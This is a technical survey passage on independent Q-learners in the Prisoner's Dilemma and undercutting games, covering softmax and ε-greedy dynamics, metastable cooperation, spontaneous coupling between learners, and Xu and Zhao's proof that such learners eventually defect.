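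It is easy to construct a game in which this happens. In the table below, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **C** | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

C is the best action for each player whatever the other does, so eliminating A and B solves the game. But suppose both players have a Q-value of −1 for C, which they could have learned by playing it against each other, and 0 for A and B. They will then play only A and B, since these never earn less than 0 as long as neither player tries C. The row player wins if the actions match and the column player wins if they differ. Whoever is losing eventually switches to the other action, which makes the other player lose, so they keep switching and never discover that C would now earn 2.

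The objection does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Xu and Zhao prove that cycles of this kind cannot last in a class of games that includes it, so without exploration the learners always settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

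## Softmax learning in continuous time: a prediction of defection, and temporary cooperation

Dolgopolov's result applies when the learning rate is fixed and exploration disappears. An older line of research instead fixes the temperature and lets the learning rate α approach 0. In this slow-learning limit, the randomness of individual rounds averages out and the learners follow a deterministic path that differential equations can describe. For softmax learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual equations predict mostly defection at low temperatures, whatever the payoffs and the starting point.

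### From single updates to a differential equation

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived these equations. The derivation has three steps:

1. Divide time into short intervals and shrink the learning rate in proportion to their length.
2. Within an interval, let the learner sample its actions at fixed probabilities and calculate the average payoff r(a) of each action a.
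3. At the end of the interval, move each Q-value slightly toward that action's average payoff.

As the intervals shrink, Q(a) changes at the rate α[r(a) − Q(a)]. A softmax learner's Q-values determine its choice probabilities, so the same process gives an equation for the probability x(a) of each action:

(1/x(a)) · dx(a)/dt = (α/T)[r(a) − r̄] − α[ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)]

r̄ is the learner's average payoff across its actions. The first term is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads if it does better than the population average. Here the types are the learner's actions. The second term pulls the probabilities toward equality, much as mutation keeps rare types from dying out.

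With two actions, it is simpler to follow defection's lead, D = Q(defect) − Q(cooperate). If the opponent cooperates with probability y, then

dD/dt = α[y(z − w) + (1 − y)(v − u) − D]

Defection's lead over cooperation moves toward the extra payoff that defection earns against the current opponent. This extra payoff is always positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the learner ends up cooperating less than half the time. The equation depends on z − w and v − u, whereas the 2006 condition for cooperation compares w − v with v − u and does not include z.

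With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), defection earns 1 more against either action, so y drops out of the equation. D approaches 1, and the probability of cooperating approaches 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). This limit is 27% at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5 and 1.8% at T = 0.25. A player with Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection starts at D = −8. According to the equation, it prefers defection after (ln 9)/α rounds, which is 44 rounds at α = 0.05.

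### A single rest point

A rest point is a pair of choice probabilities at which neither player's probabilities change. Ardeshir Kianercy and Aram Galstyan worked out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* how many rest points each type of game has.

The proof first rules out endless cycles. Many pairs of learners with slightly different Q-values form a patch in the plane whose axes are the two players' values of D, and the equations shrink the area of every such patch at a constant rate. The area enclosed by a cycle would stay the same, so no cycle can exist, and every path must end at a rest point. If there is only one rest point, all starting points lead to it.

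When both players have the same temperature, a game with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, has a single rest point. The Stag Hunt, in which each hunter wants to hunt a stag if the other does and a hare otherwise, has three Nash equilibria, one of them in mixed strategies. At low temperatures it also has three rest points. Two of these are stable, so the starting point determines whether the hunters end up with the stag. Above a critical temperature, only one rest point remains.

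Kianercy and Galstyan found that some games with one equilibrium can have additional rest points when the players' temperatures are unequal. This cannot happen with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), because each player's D approaches 1 regardless of what the other player does.

Economists call the rest points logit quantal response equilibria, in which each player makes a softmax choice based on what its actions earn against the other's current behavior. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that the equations converge to such equilibria in all weighted potential games, with any number of players and even when their exploration rates differ. In a weighted potential game, a player's gain from switching actions equals the change in a single function shared by all players, multiplied by a fixed weight for that player.

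Every symmetric game with two players and two actions is a potential game. For the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), the potential function is the number of defectors, since switching to defection always gains a player 1. If both players have the same temperature T, the equations steadily increase the expected number of defectors plus T times the entropy of the players' choices. This sum does not depend on the large gain from mutual cooperation.

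### Why slow learners cooperated anyway

At T = 0.5, two players who each independently cooperate 12% of the time both cooperate in 1.4% of rounds, which is fewer than one pair in 50 on average. Yet with these payoffs and α = 0.05, 48 of Waltman and Kaymak's 50 softmax pairs ended up cooperating.

The third step of the derivation accounts for much of this conflict. It updates both Q-values in every interval, whereas the actual algorithm updates only the action played. An action that the learner plays with probability x(a) therefore has a Q-value that changes at an average rate of

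αx(a)[r(a) − Q(a)]

The extra factor x(a) greatly slows learning about defection when both players cooperate. Suppose again that both players have Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Defecting would now earn 10, so the estimate of 1 is too low. With equal updates and α = 0.05, it would rise by 0.45 in the first round. But at T = 0.5 the player defects only once in nine million rounds, so the estimate rises nine million times more slowly.

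The table gives approximate times until such a pair prefers defection at α = 0.05, assuming that both players' Q-values change in step and ignoring chance fluctuations:

| Temperature | Rounds if both Q-values update equally often | Rounds if only the played action's Q-value updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 10 million |
| 0.25 | 44 | 45 trillion |

Kianercy and Galstyan mention the problem in a footnote. They write that rarely played actions would receive few updates, which might affect convergence, and suggest scaling each update to compensate. According to Goll and colleagues, the 2003 derivation assumes equal updates without saying so, and several later papers used the equations without mentioning the discrepancy.

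### Changing the algorithm to fit the equations

Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls, one of the authors of the 2003 derivation, identified the cause of the discrepancy in 2010. They kept the equations and changed the algorithm. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning gives a larger weight to payoffs from rarely played actions, by replacing the learning rate α with

α · min(β/x(a), 1)

where β is a small constant. An action with a probability of 1% then receives updates ten times as large as one with a probability of 10%, if β is no greater than 1%. The differences in size and frequency cancel out, so both Q-values change at the average speed that the equations assume. Kaisers and Tuyls argued that the modified algorithm also learns more stably.

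The cancellation works only for actions whose probability is at least β. Below that, the formula caps the learning rate at α, because an update should not move a Q-value past the payoff. For the cooperating pair at T = 0.5, with β = 0.01, the probability of defection is about 0.0000001, so the cap applies and the estimate for defection rises as slowly as in ordinary Q-learning. To avoid the cap, β would have to be so small that the players learned almost nothing from cooperating. Frequency adjustment therefore makes the algorithm follow the equations at moderate temperatures, but it would not end this kind of cooperation much sooner.

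Batch learning has a similar limit. A batch learner plays many rounds without changing its choice probabilities, then updates each action's Q-value with that action's average payoff. With infinitely large batches, it plays both actions in every batch, so both Q-values update together. Goll and colleagues cite work by Barfuss in which batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds were enough for good agreement with the deterministic model. In mutual cooperation at T = 0.5, however, only about one in 900 batches of 10,000 rounds would contain a defection by a given player.

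### Changing the equations to fit the algorithm

Goll and colleagues left the algorithm as it was and put the update frequencies into the equations. In each round of their model, every Q-value changes by the average amount that the real algorithm would change it:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + αx(a)[r(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here max Q is the higher of the learner's two current Q-values. The model has the same rest point as the earlier equations because the factor x(a) affects only how fast each Q-value moves. The discount factor γ does not affect the players' choices at the rest point either, since it adds the same amount to both Q-values there.

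Away from the rest point, the two models behave very differently. In the earlier equations, a player's choice probabilities are enough to predict what it does next, but in the new model the Q-values themselves matter. A player that is equally likely to choose either action may have Q-values of 0 for both or 25 for both, and it will learn differently in each case.

Goll and colleagues tested the model against runs of the actual algorithm with the payoffs (0, 1, 3, 5), T = 1 and α = 0.01. At the rest point for this game, each player cooperates 23% of the time. With γ = 0, the learners approached it from all the starting points tested. With γ = 0.8, some pairs first cooperated for a very long time, including the pair mentioned earlier that stopped after about two million rounds.

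This temporary cooperation required suitable starting conditions. The players had to begin with a fairly high probability of cooperating, and their initial Q-values had to be low. The discount factor then widened the gap between the Q-values:

- With γ = 0, a cooperating player's Q-value for cooperation levels off near 3. If its Q-value for defection is still about −1, as it was at the start of some runs, the gap is 4, and at T = 1 the player defects about once in 55 rounds. It soon discovers what defection earns.
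- With γ = 0.8, the Q-value for cooperation rises to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The Q-value for defection would rise too if the player tried defecting, but it hardly ever does. The gap can reach almost 16, at which the player defects only once in several million rounds.

High initial Q-values prevented these long phases. When the average initial Q-value was 25, the maximum discounted return from always exploiting a cooperator at γ = 0.8, the Q-value of whichever action a player took fell. The other action soon looked better, so the players kept trying both.

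In the deterministic model, a pair with identical Q-values and an initial cooperation probability of 90% eventually reaches the rest point. In one place Goll and colleagues say this takes four billion steps, and in another 40 million. The smaller number fits a gap of almost 16. With γ = 0.97, a similar pair keeps cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run, although it is not at a rest point of the equations.

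They call such phases metastable, meaning that they last a very long time but are not permanent. They warn that an observer who looks only at the players' choices can easily mistake these phases for convergence, and recommend checking all the Q-values for slow drift. Even this check may fail at very low temperatures, because the players may never defect during a simulation, which leaves their Q-values for defection unchanged.

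*Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig, 2026), the journal version of the study, again reports both the temporary cooperation and a second phenomenon, in which the players' behavior never settles.

### Players that take turns cooperating

With γ = 0.8, pairs with even slightly different starting probabilities did not end up at the rest point. In one run, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%. Within a few hundred rounds, Player 2 was defecting almost all the time, while Player 1 cooperated about 27% of the time. This lasted about 70,000 rounds, and then the players began to oscillate.

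Goll and colleagues explain the first phase using the values that each player's Q-values would reach if the other player's behavior stayed the same. For Player 2, these are 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection. Player 2 mostly defects, so its Q-value for defection reaches 10.4 quickly, while its Q-value for cooperation climbs slowly. Until the Q-value for cooperation catches up, Player 2 greatly underestimates the value of cooperating.

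When Player 2 finally starts cooperating more, both of Player 1's actions earn more. Player 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so the improvement mainly raises its Q-value for defection, which jumps ahead of its Q-value for cooperation. Player 1 then almost stops cooperating. This lowers Player 2's payoffs from defection, so Player 2 cooperates even more. The players have now swapped roles, and the process repeats in the other direction, but each later swap takes less time than the first.

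At T = 1, the rest point is stable if γ is below about 0.75. Above that value, small differences between the players grow until the pair settles into a regular cycle. This change is a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Above about 0.95, nearby pairs move away from the rest point without first circling it.

The same stability test, applied to the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), shows that such instability can occur even with γ = 0, the value that Waltman and Kaymak used. Let x be the probability of cooperation at the rest point. For a small α, differences between the players then grow if

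9x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) > T

The left side is 0.82 at T = 1, so the rest point is stable there. At T = 0.5 the left side is 0.72, and the rest point is unstable. It is unstable for T between about 0.31 and 0.86. Once the equations include the update frequencies, the prediction that slow learners cooperate 12% of the time at T = 0.5 therefore fails even without chance events.

This instability does not by itself produce mutual cooperation, because it moves the two players in opposite directions. The 48 pairs probably started cooperating by chance. Near the rest point at T = 0.5, both players cooperate about once in 70 rounds. At α = 0.05, one such round raises each player's Q-value for cooperation by about 0.4, while defection leads by only 1. A few of these rounds in quick succession can make both players prefer cooperation. They then keep cooperating because they rarely try defection, so its Q-value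 is rarely updated and stays too low.

### Does temporary cooperation contradict the 2006 theorem?

Goll and colleagues describe the cooperation they observed as temporary rather than as an equilibrium. This does not refute Waltman and Kaymak's theorem, which assumes α = 1, γ = 0 and a temperature close to 0. The payoffs (0, 1, 3, 5) also lie exactly on the theorem's boundary, where it does not predict that cooperation will prevail.

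The theorem concerns only the long-run share of time that the learners spend cooperating, so it does not require any spell of cooperation to last forever. A deterministic model can show how cooperation ends, but it cannot determine this share because it cannot include the lucky rounds that start cooperation again.

The two approaches also make different things small. Take the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10).

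As α approaches 0 at a fixed low temperature, the time needed to leave mutual cooperation grows in proportion to 1/α. The time needed to start cooperating grows exponentially with 1/α, because each round in which both players happen to cooperate changes the Q-values less, so the players need more such rounds close together. For sufficiently slow learners, cooperation that has ended therefore practically never returns.

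If T approaches 0 at a fixed α, the times needed to leave cooperation and defection both grow exponentially with 1/T, and which is longer depends on the costs of the mistakes involved. The rough calculation used above for other payoffs gives a cost of 8 for leaving cooperation and, at α = 0.05, a cost of 2.7 for leaving defection, so cooperation prevails. The two costs are equal at an α of about 0.009. Below that, defection prevails in this limit as well.

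The size of α therefore matters more than the order of the limits. Both approaches predict defection for extremely slow learners, but at low temperatures a learning rate of 0.05 is too large for the slow-learning limit to apply to these payoffs.

The 2006 simulations support this. Until the temperature fell to 1, after about 384,000 rounds, a spell of cooperation would have lasted only thousands of rounds. Most of the 48 pairs must therefore have started their final spell in the last 116,000 rounds. At the final temperature of 0.5, a spell would last about ten million rounds. If the temperature had stayed at 0.5, and the pairs had taken no longer to return to cooperation than they took to find it in those runs, they would have cooperated about 99% of the time, even though their cooperation would have been metastable.

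Researchers still use deterministic equations of this kind. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses a version that averages over the players' choices, and describes the corresponding random learners as spending most of their time near its stable rest points. This is reasonable when each update is small or averages many rounds, but it fails for the softmax learners of the 2006 theorem. With suitable payoffs and low temperatures, those learners spend almost all their time in mutual cooperation, where the deterministic equations have no rest point at any positive temperature. Goll and colleagues suggest adding noise to their model to predict when metastable phases end. Such noise would also be needed to predict how often cooperation starts again.

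## Cooperation under ε-greedy exploration: Banchio and Mantegazza's coupling mechanism

At a learning rate of α = 1, ε-greedy learners defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet 48 of Waltman and Kaymak's 50 ε-greedy pairs ended up cooperating at α = 0.05 with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10). The slow-learning limit can explain this if its equations include how often a learner updates each Q-value.

### Endless cycles above the Nash payoff

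*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) studied ε-greedy learners in the slow-learning limit. In one Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (0, 1, 3, 4), ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the two players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45. Mutual defection would have earned each player 1, and mutual cooperation 3.

These players never settled down. They went through four phases again and again:

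1. Both players prefer cooperation. Through exploration, each gradually learns that defecting against a cooperator pays more, until Player 1 comes to prefer it.
2. Player 1 defects, and both of Player 2's Q-values fall until neither player has a clear preference.
3. The pair switches rapidly between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Player 1 defects. Player 2's Q-values keep falling.
4. Player 2's Q-values become so low that defection looks better to it whatever Player 1 does. It defects, Player 1's Q-values fall, and both players return to cooperation.

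If the fourth phase starts too late, it can last long enough to make mutual defection permanent. Wunder and colleagues proved that some starting values always lead to mutual defection, while others lead to endless cycles with average payoffs above the Nash payoff. In the cycles, the time spent cooperating grows in proportion to 1/ε, so behavior approaches full cooperation as ε approaches 0. The 2006 theorem gives the opposite result for α = 1. The results differ because Wunder and colleagues let α go to 0 before ε.

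### A family of games

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explained how such cooperation arises and when to expect it. In their game, each of two players has two dollars and can keep them or contribute them to a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Contributing is cooperation, and the payoffs are u = g, v = 2, w = 2g and z = 2 + g. Whatever the other player does, keeping the money earns 2 − g more than contributing it. A higher g reduces this gain from defecting and raises the payoff from mutual cooperation.

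Subtracting g from every payoff and multiplying by 5 turns these into (0, 10 − 5g, 5g, 10). This transformation does not affect an ε-greedy learner's choices if its starting Q-values change in the same way. The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) therefore correspond to the game with g = 1.8, and the example of Wunder and colleagues corresponds to the game with g = 1.5.

Banchio and Mantegazza ran at least 100 simulations of memoryless learners for each value of g, with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. They started all Q-values above the highest attainable return, so both players tried both actions early. The players learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they preferred cooperation for most of the last 20,000 of the 100,000 rounds, with short, irregular spells of defection.

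### How the players' estimates become coupled

To explain these spells, Banchio and Mantegazza used equations for the slow-learning limit that include the update frequencies, as the later model of Goll and colleagues does. For g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the average rescaled payoffs are:

| Both players prefer | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Rounds that update cooperation | Rounds that update defection |
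|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 8.55 | 9.55 | 95% | 5% |
| Defection | 0.45 | 1.45 | 5% | 95% |

Defecting earns 1 more in both rows, so a learner that had the correct averages for either row would defect. But the learner compares Q-values that it updates at very different speeds.

Suppose both players prefer cooperation and value it at about 8.55. Their Q-values for defection rise slowly toward 9.55, because each defects in only one round in 20. Eventually one player's Q-value for defection overtakes its Q-value for cooperation, and that player starts defecting. This makes cooperation unprofitable for the other player, who soon defects as well.

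Now both Q-values are too high, but the Q-value for defection falls about 17 times as fast, because the players defect in 95% of rounds. It soon drops below the Q-value for cooperation, which still reflects payoffs from mutual cooperation. Both players then start cooperating again at about the same time, before either has learned how little cooperation earns against a defector.

The actual algorithm can go through such an episode in three rounds. In this example, α = 0.05 and nobody explores. Each pair of Q-values gives cooperation first:

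| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's Q-values | Player 2's Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8.50, 8.60 | 8.50, 8.40 |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 8.50, 8.67 | 8.08, 8.40 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 8.50, 8.29 | 8.08, 8.03 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 8.53, 8.29 | 8.12, 8.03 |

A single round of mutual defection makes both players prefer cooperation again. At α = 1, the same round would have left Player 2 valuing cooperation at 0.

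Banchio and Mantegazza call this process spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but each player's payoff depends on both players' actions, so their Q-values tend to rise and fall together. The players then choose the same action as each other too often to learn what each action earns when the opponent chooses the other one.

### Why cooperation needs a high g

If both players start with the same Q-values, the cycles shrink in the slow-learning limit to a single point at which the two actions have equal Q-values. The players divide their time between preferring cooperation and preferring defection. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that this cooperative point exists only if

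ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Otherwise, all starting values lead to mutual defection. In this family of games, (2 − g)/g equals (v − u)/(w − u), the ratio that set the threshold for α in the 2008 Cournot study. The table applies their formulas:

| g | Rescaled payoffs | Cooperation possible if ε is below | Predicted time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (0, 4, 6, 10) | 0.18 | 86% |
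| 1.4 | (0, 3, 7, 10) | 0.35 | 95% |
| 1.6 | (0, 2, 8, 10) | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1.8 | (0, 1, 9, 10) | 0.67 | 99% |

More exploration undermines cooperation. Players who both prefer cooperation learn faster that defecting has a higher payoff, and players who both prefer defection learn faster that cooperating against a defector has a low payoff.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when g is low. At g = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, a player that defects while both prefer cooperation earns 4 more on the rescaled payoffs than by cooperating, so its Q-value for defection catches up quickly. Mutual defection then lowers that Q-value only to 4.3. The players can return to cooperation only if their Q-values for cooperation are still above roughly 4.3, and even mutual cooperation earns just 5.7. At g = 1.8, defecting earns only 1 more, and the range is wider, from 1.45 to 8.55.

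The starting values matter even when the cooperative point exists, because players whose initial Q-values for cooperation are too low go to mutual defection and stay there. Conjeaud (2023), in *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, simulated the same games with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, but drew the starting Q-values at random from the range of returns that each action can yield. He detected no coupling below a g of about 1.4, even where the theory allows it. He suggests that his detection method might be responsible, but that in any case pairs reach coupling with negligible probability when g is too low. Such a low probability is plausible given his starting values, because at g = 1.2 only one pair in nine starts with both players' Q-values for cooperation above the return from mutual defection, compared with about four in five at g = 1.8.

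The cooperative point also has weaker mathematical support than the equations themselves. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the random process approaches the equations as long as neither player's preference changes. The cooperative point lies exactly where preferences change, so they extended the equations to it with a standard method for systems whose rules change abruptly.

When the starting values differ, the equations become chaotic. In one example, a tiny difference between two starting points grew by 20 orders of magnitude. In another, the players still spent over 90% of the time with nearly equal Q-values for the two actions, so Banchio and Mantegazza consider the symmetric case a reasonable guide.

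### Why the cycles are not retaliation

Like the memoryless Cournot firms, these learners react only to their own payoffs, even though a spell of mutual defection followed by renewed cooperation resembles a price war that punishes a cheating firm. In the example above, Player 2 switches to defection because its Q-value for cooperation has fallen from 8.50 to 8.08, below its Q-value for defection.

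If Player 2's Q-value for defection had been 5 instead of 8.40, it would have kept cooperating through 10 defections by Player 1 and switched only after the eleventh. Its response depends on what it earned from defecting in the past, whereas a player following a punishment strategy would respond to the defection itself. Player 2 later returns to cooperation because mutual defection has lowered its Q-value for defection, not because it forgives Player 1.

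Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call coupling a form of collusion. They argue that its outcomes look the same as when firms monitor each other imperfectly and use punishments. Under Calvano and colleagues' definition, it would be spurious collusion, because no threat keeps the players from defecting.

The coupling account implies that cooperation should suffer if the players no longer update simultaneously. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested this with two firms that revise their prices at random moments. Whenever one firm revises its price, the other does too with probability q, so at q = 1 they always move together, as in the usual simulations. Memoryless ε-greedy firms did not collude when q was low. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that revising at different times prevents the firms from returning together to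 prices that benefit both.

### Learners that update every action

Coupling also depends on each learner updating only the action it plays, so at ε = 0.1 a player updates its preferred action 19 times as often as the other. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that when every player has a dominant strategy and keeps exploring a little, learners that update all actions at the same speed learn their dominant strategies.

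One way to equalize the speeds is to update both Q-values after each round, using what the other action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), the payoff used to update defection is then always 1 higher than the one for cooperation. At α = 0.05, two cooperating players with Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection would prefer defection after 43 rounds and would never switch back. Xu and Zhao proved that such learners end up defecting even if they never explore.

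The learner needs extra information for this, and Banchio and Mantegazza propose that market operators provide it. In one of their examples, two advertisers choose which of three search keywords to bid on, and bidding on all three is the dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 simulations, each advertiser learned to avoid its rival's brand keyword, which doubled both expected payoffs compared with bidding on everything. Telling each advertiser after every auction what it would have taken to win would let the algorithms evaluate the bids they did not make.

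### Where the prediction fails

Banchio and Mantegazza's predicted cooperation rates closely matched their own simulations. Xu and Zhao found much larger discrepancies when they changed the parameters. They lengthened the simulations in proportion to 1/(αε), from 100,000 rounds to as many as 10 billion.

According to the theory, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 should make cooperation more frequent and extend it to almost every g above 1. In the simulations, cooperation emerged only when g was about 1.6 or higher. Also cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the learners closer to the slow-learning limit, but it raised the threshold to about 1.8. The theory also implies that the discount factor γ does not affect the cooperation rate. But with ε back at 0.1 and α at 0.05, cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer for g up to 1.6.

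Xu and Zhao attribute the discrepancies to broken symmetry. The equations change each Q-value by its average amount, so two players that start with equal Q-values keep them equal. In the actual algorithm, one player may by chance explore more often than the other, and their Q-values drift apart. The players can stay nearly symmetric for a long time, but once the differences have built up and they have fallen into mutual defection, they have difficulty getting out.

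In the earlier example, such differences affect how far Player 1's defection lowers Player 2's Q-value for cooperation. When Player 2's Q-value for defection is 8.40, its Q-value for cooperation falls only to 8.08. When the Q-value for defection is 5, Player 2 keeps cooperating until its Q-value for cooperation has fallen to 4.8. If several such episodes push both players' Q-values for cooperation below the payoff from mutual defection, only joint exploration can raise them again. At ε = 0.00001, both players cooperate through exploration in the same round about once in 40 billion rounds, which is longer than any of these simulations.

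Unequal Q-values alone do not explain the breakdown, since Banchio and Mantegazza's equations can sustain cooperation from unequal starting points too. How often the players explore, relative to how fast they learn, probably matters as well. The Q-value of a player's preferred action takes roughly 1/(α(1 − γ)) rounds to adjust to new payoffs. The table shows how often each player takes its less preferred action in that time:

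| ε | α | γ | Rounds to adjust | Less preferred action | Xu and Zhao's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 2,000 | 100 times | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20 | Once | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 2,000 | 0.01 times | Cooperation from g of about 1.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 20,000 | 0.1 times | Cooperation from g of about 1.8 |

The equations treat exploration as steady and as affecting both players equally. This is a fair description of the first row, and Banchio and Mantegazza's own simulations, with about 10 such actions in the same time, are close to it. In the last two rows, the players usually adjust completely to one exploration before the next occurs, so even at α = 0.005 they may learn too fast for the approximation to hold. If so, the simulations show that the limit in which α approaches 0 at a fixed ε can be a poor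 guide when exploration is very rare, but they do not refute it.

Xu and Zhao describe the two approaches as complementary. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate approach 0 while the players keep exploring, whereas Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate positive and let exploration approach 0. They prove that only mutual defection survives in that limit. They call the cycles "the appearance rather than the essence" of cooperation between memoryless learners, because a pair can drift toward permanent defection while still cycling.

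## Why ε-greedy cooperation ends, and why it can take so long: Xu and Zhao's theorem

Xu and Zhao proved that memoryless Q-learners with rare ε-greedy exploration defect in the long run, at any learning rate. Coupled cycles of cooperation and defection can only delay this outcome, but the delay can last longer than any ordinary simulation. The August 2026 version of their paper is subtitled *Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall*, and about half of it concerns how long cooperation takes to end.

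### Games of undercutting

The theorem covers two-player games in which both players choose from the same ranked list of actions. It is easiest to think of these as prices. The games satisfy four conditions:

- If both players choose the same price, they earn more the higher it is, and even the lowest shared price is better than losing.
- The player with the higher price loses, and receives the same low payoff whatever the two prices are.
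- If both charge the same price and it is not the lowest one, either player could earn more by switching to some lower price.
- A higher price by the opponent never reduces a player's payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the case with two prices. Defection is the low price, cooperation is the high one, and u is the loser's payoff. The class also includes first-price and second-price auctions and Bertrand competition, in which firms sell identical goods and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. It does not include the Cournot market in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 paper, because a firm that produces less than its rival there still sells its output. Xu and Zhao say a companion paper extends their analysis to Cournot competition.

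In all these games, the only strict Nash equilibrium is for both players to charge the lowest price. By the theorem, exactly one state is stochastically stable as ε approaches 0. In this Nash state, both players charge the lowest price, and each player's Q-value for a higher price equals the value of trying that price once against an opponent who charges the lowest price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor γ of 0, the Nash state is state m16 of the 2006 proof, where each player has Q-values of v for defection and u for cooperation.

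The learning rate α can take any value in (0, 1] and may differ between the players. The discount factor γ can take any value in [0, 1). The 2006 theorem for ε-greedy learners is the special case with two actions, α = 1 and γ = 0. Dolgopolov had already covered lower learning rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Xu and Zhao's theorem adds positive discount factors and larger numbers of actions.

Players may explore some actions more often than others, and the probability of an exploration may depend on the Q-values, as long as it stays between two fixed multiples of ε. Xu and Zhao also assume that Q-values lie on a fine grid, like the numbers in a computer, which keeps the number of states finite.

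### Out of cooperation one exploration at a time

The proof relies on the Nash state being harder to leave than any other absorbing state. The players can get from any other absorbing state to the Nash state through a series of single explorations, each by one player alone, but they can leave the Nash state only if both explore at about the same time.

The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) with α = 0.05 and γ = 0 show what such a series looks like. Suppose that only Player 2 explores, and so rarely that Player 1's Q-value for cooperation recovers between explorations. The table lists the Q-value for cooperation first:

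| Stage | Player 1's Q-values | Player 2's Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Player 2 has defected alone 43 times and now prefers defection | 8.55, 1 | 9, 9.01 |
| After 42 more rounds without exploration, Player 1 gives up cooperation | 0.99, 1 | 9, 9.88 |

Player 2 still cooperates several times, because its Q-value for cooperation is 9. But Player 1 now defects whatever happens, so this earns Player 2 0 each time, and both players end up defecting. A few lone attempts at cooperation then lower the remaining Q-values to those of the Nash state.

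The number of explorations in the series does not matter in the limit as ε goes to zero. The wait for 43 of them, one after another, is proportional to 1/ε. The wait for both players to explore in the same round is proportional to 1/ε², and at this learning rate a pair in the Nash state needs three such rounds before both prefer cooperation. If ε is ten times smaller, the first wait is ten times longer and the second is at least a hundred times longer.

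The tree method that Dolgopolov used turns this comparison into a proof. The proof starts with the tree of moves that leads to some other absorbing state, S, with the fewest explorations. Adding the series of single explorations that starts at S changes this tree into one that leads to the Nash state. Each new link needs one exploration, and any old link it replaces needed at least one, so these replacements cannot raise the total. The new tree also needs a link out of S, which takes one exploration, but it no longer needs the link out of the Nash state, which took at least two. The tree for the Nash state therefore always needs fewer explorations, so S cannot be stochastically stable.

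### Why price cycles still wear down collusion

The hard part of the proof is showing that a suitable series exists when there are many prices. Intuitively, firms would undercut each other until they reached the lowest price. One firm tries a slightly lower price, wins the whole market and comes to prefer that price. The other sells nothing, so its Q-value for the old price falls until it switches, and eventually it undercuts in turn.

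This process can break off because Q-values for low prices are often too high. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two firms without costs share a market at a price of 1, so that each earns 0.5 per round and has a Q-value of 5 for that price. One firm tries a price of 0.2 and earns 0.2. The update moves its Q-value for this price toward 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. That value is right for a single try followed by a return to the high price, but a firm that kept charging 0.2 would earn a discounted total of only 2, even if it served the whole market.

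When undercutting brings a firm down to such a price, even the winner earns less than its Q-value estimate. Both firms then return to higher prices and start undercutting again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Based on prices alone, the cycle could continue forever.

Xu and Zhao noticed that the Q-values do not repeat the same cycle. While a firm charges its preferred price, only the Q-value of that price changes. If the firm later abandons the price without exploring, this Q-value must have fallen below another one that it used to exceed, so it is lower than when the firm adopted the price.

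Xu and Zhao's proof ranks absorbing states first by Player 1's Q-values for the lowest prices, then by the price both players charge, and finally by Player 2's Q-value for a particular profitable undercut. From every absorbing state above the lowest price, one exploration by Player 2 can lead to a state that ranks closer to the Nash state. Since there are finitely many states, a series of such steps must end with both players at the lowest price.

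### How exploration also protects collusion

Player 1 never explores in this construction. In a real run both players explore, which can undo the progress. When a firm tries a low price that would be unprofitable if kept permanently, it restores the exaggerated Q-value that the last round of undercutting had lowered.

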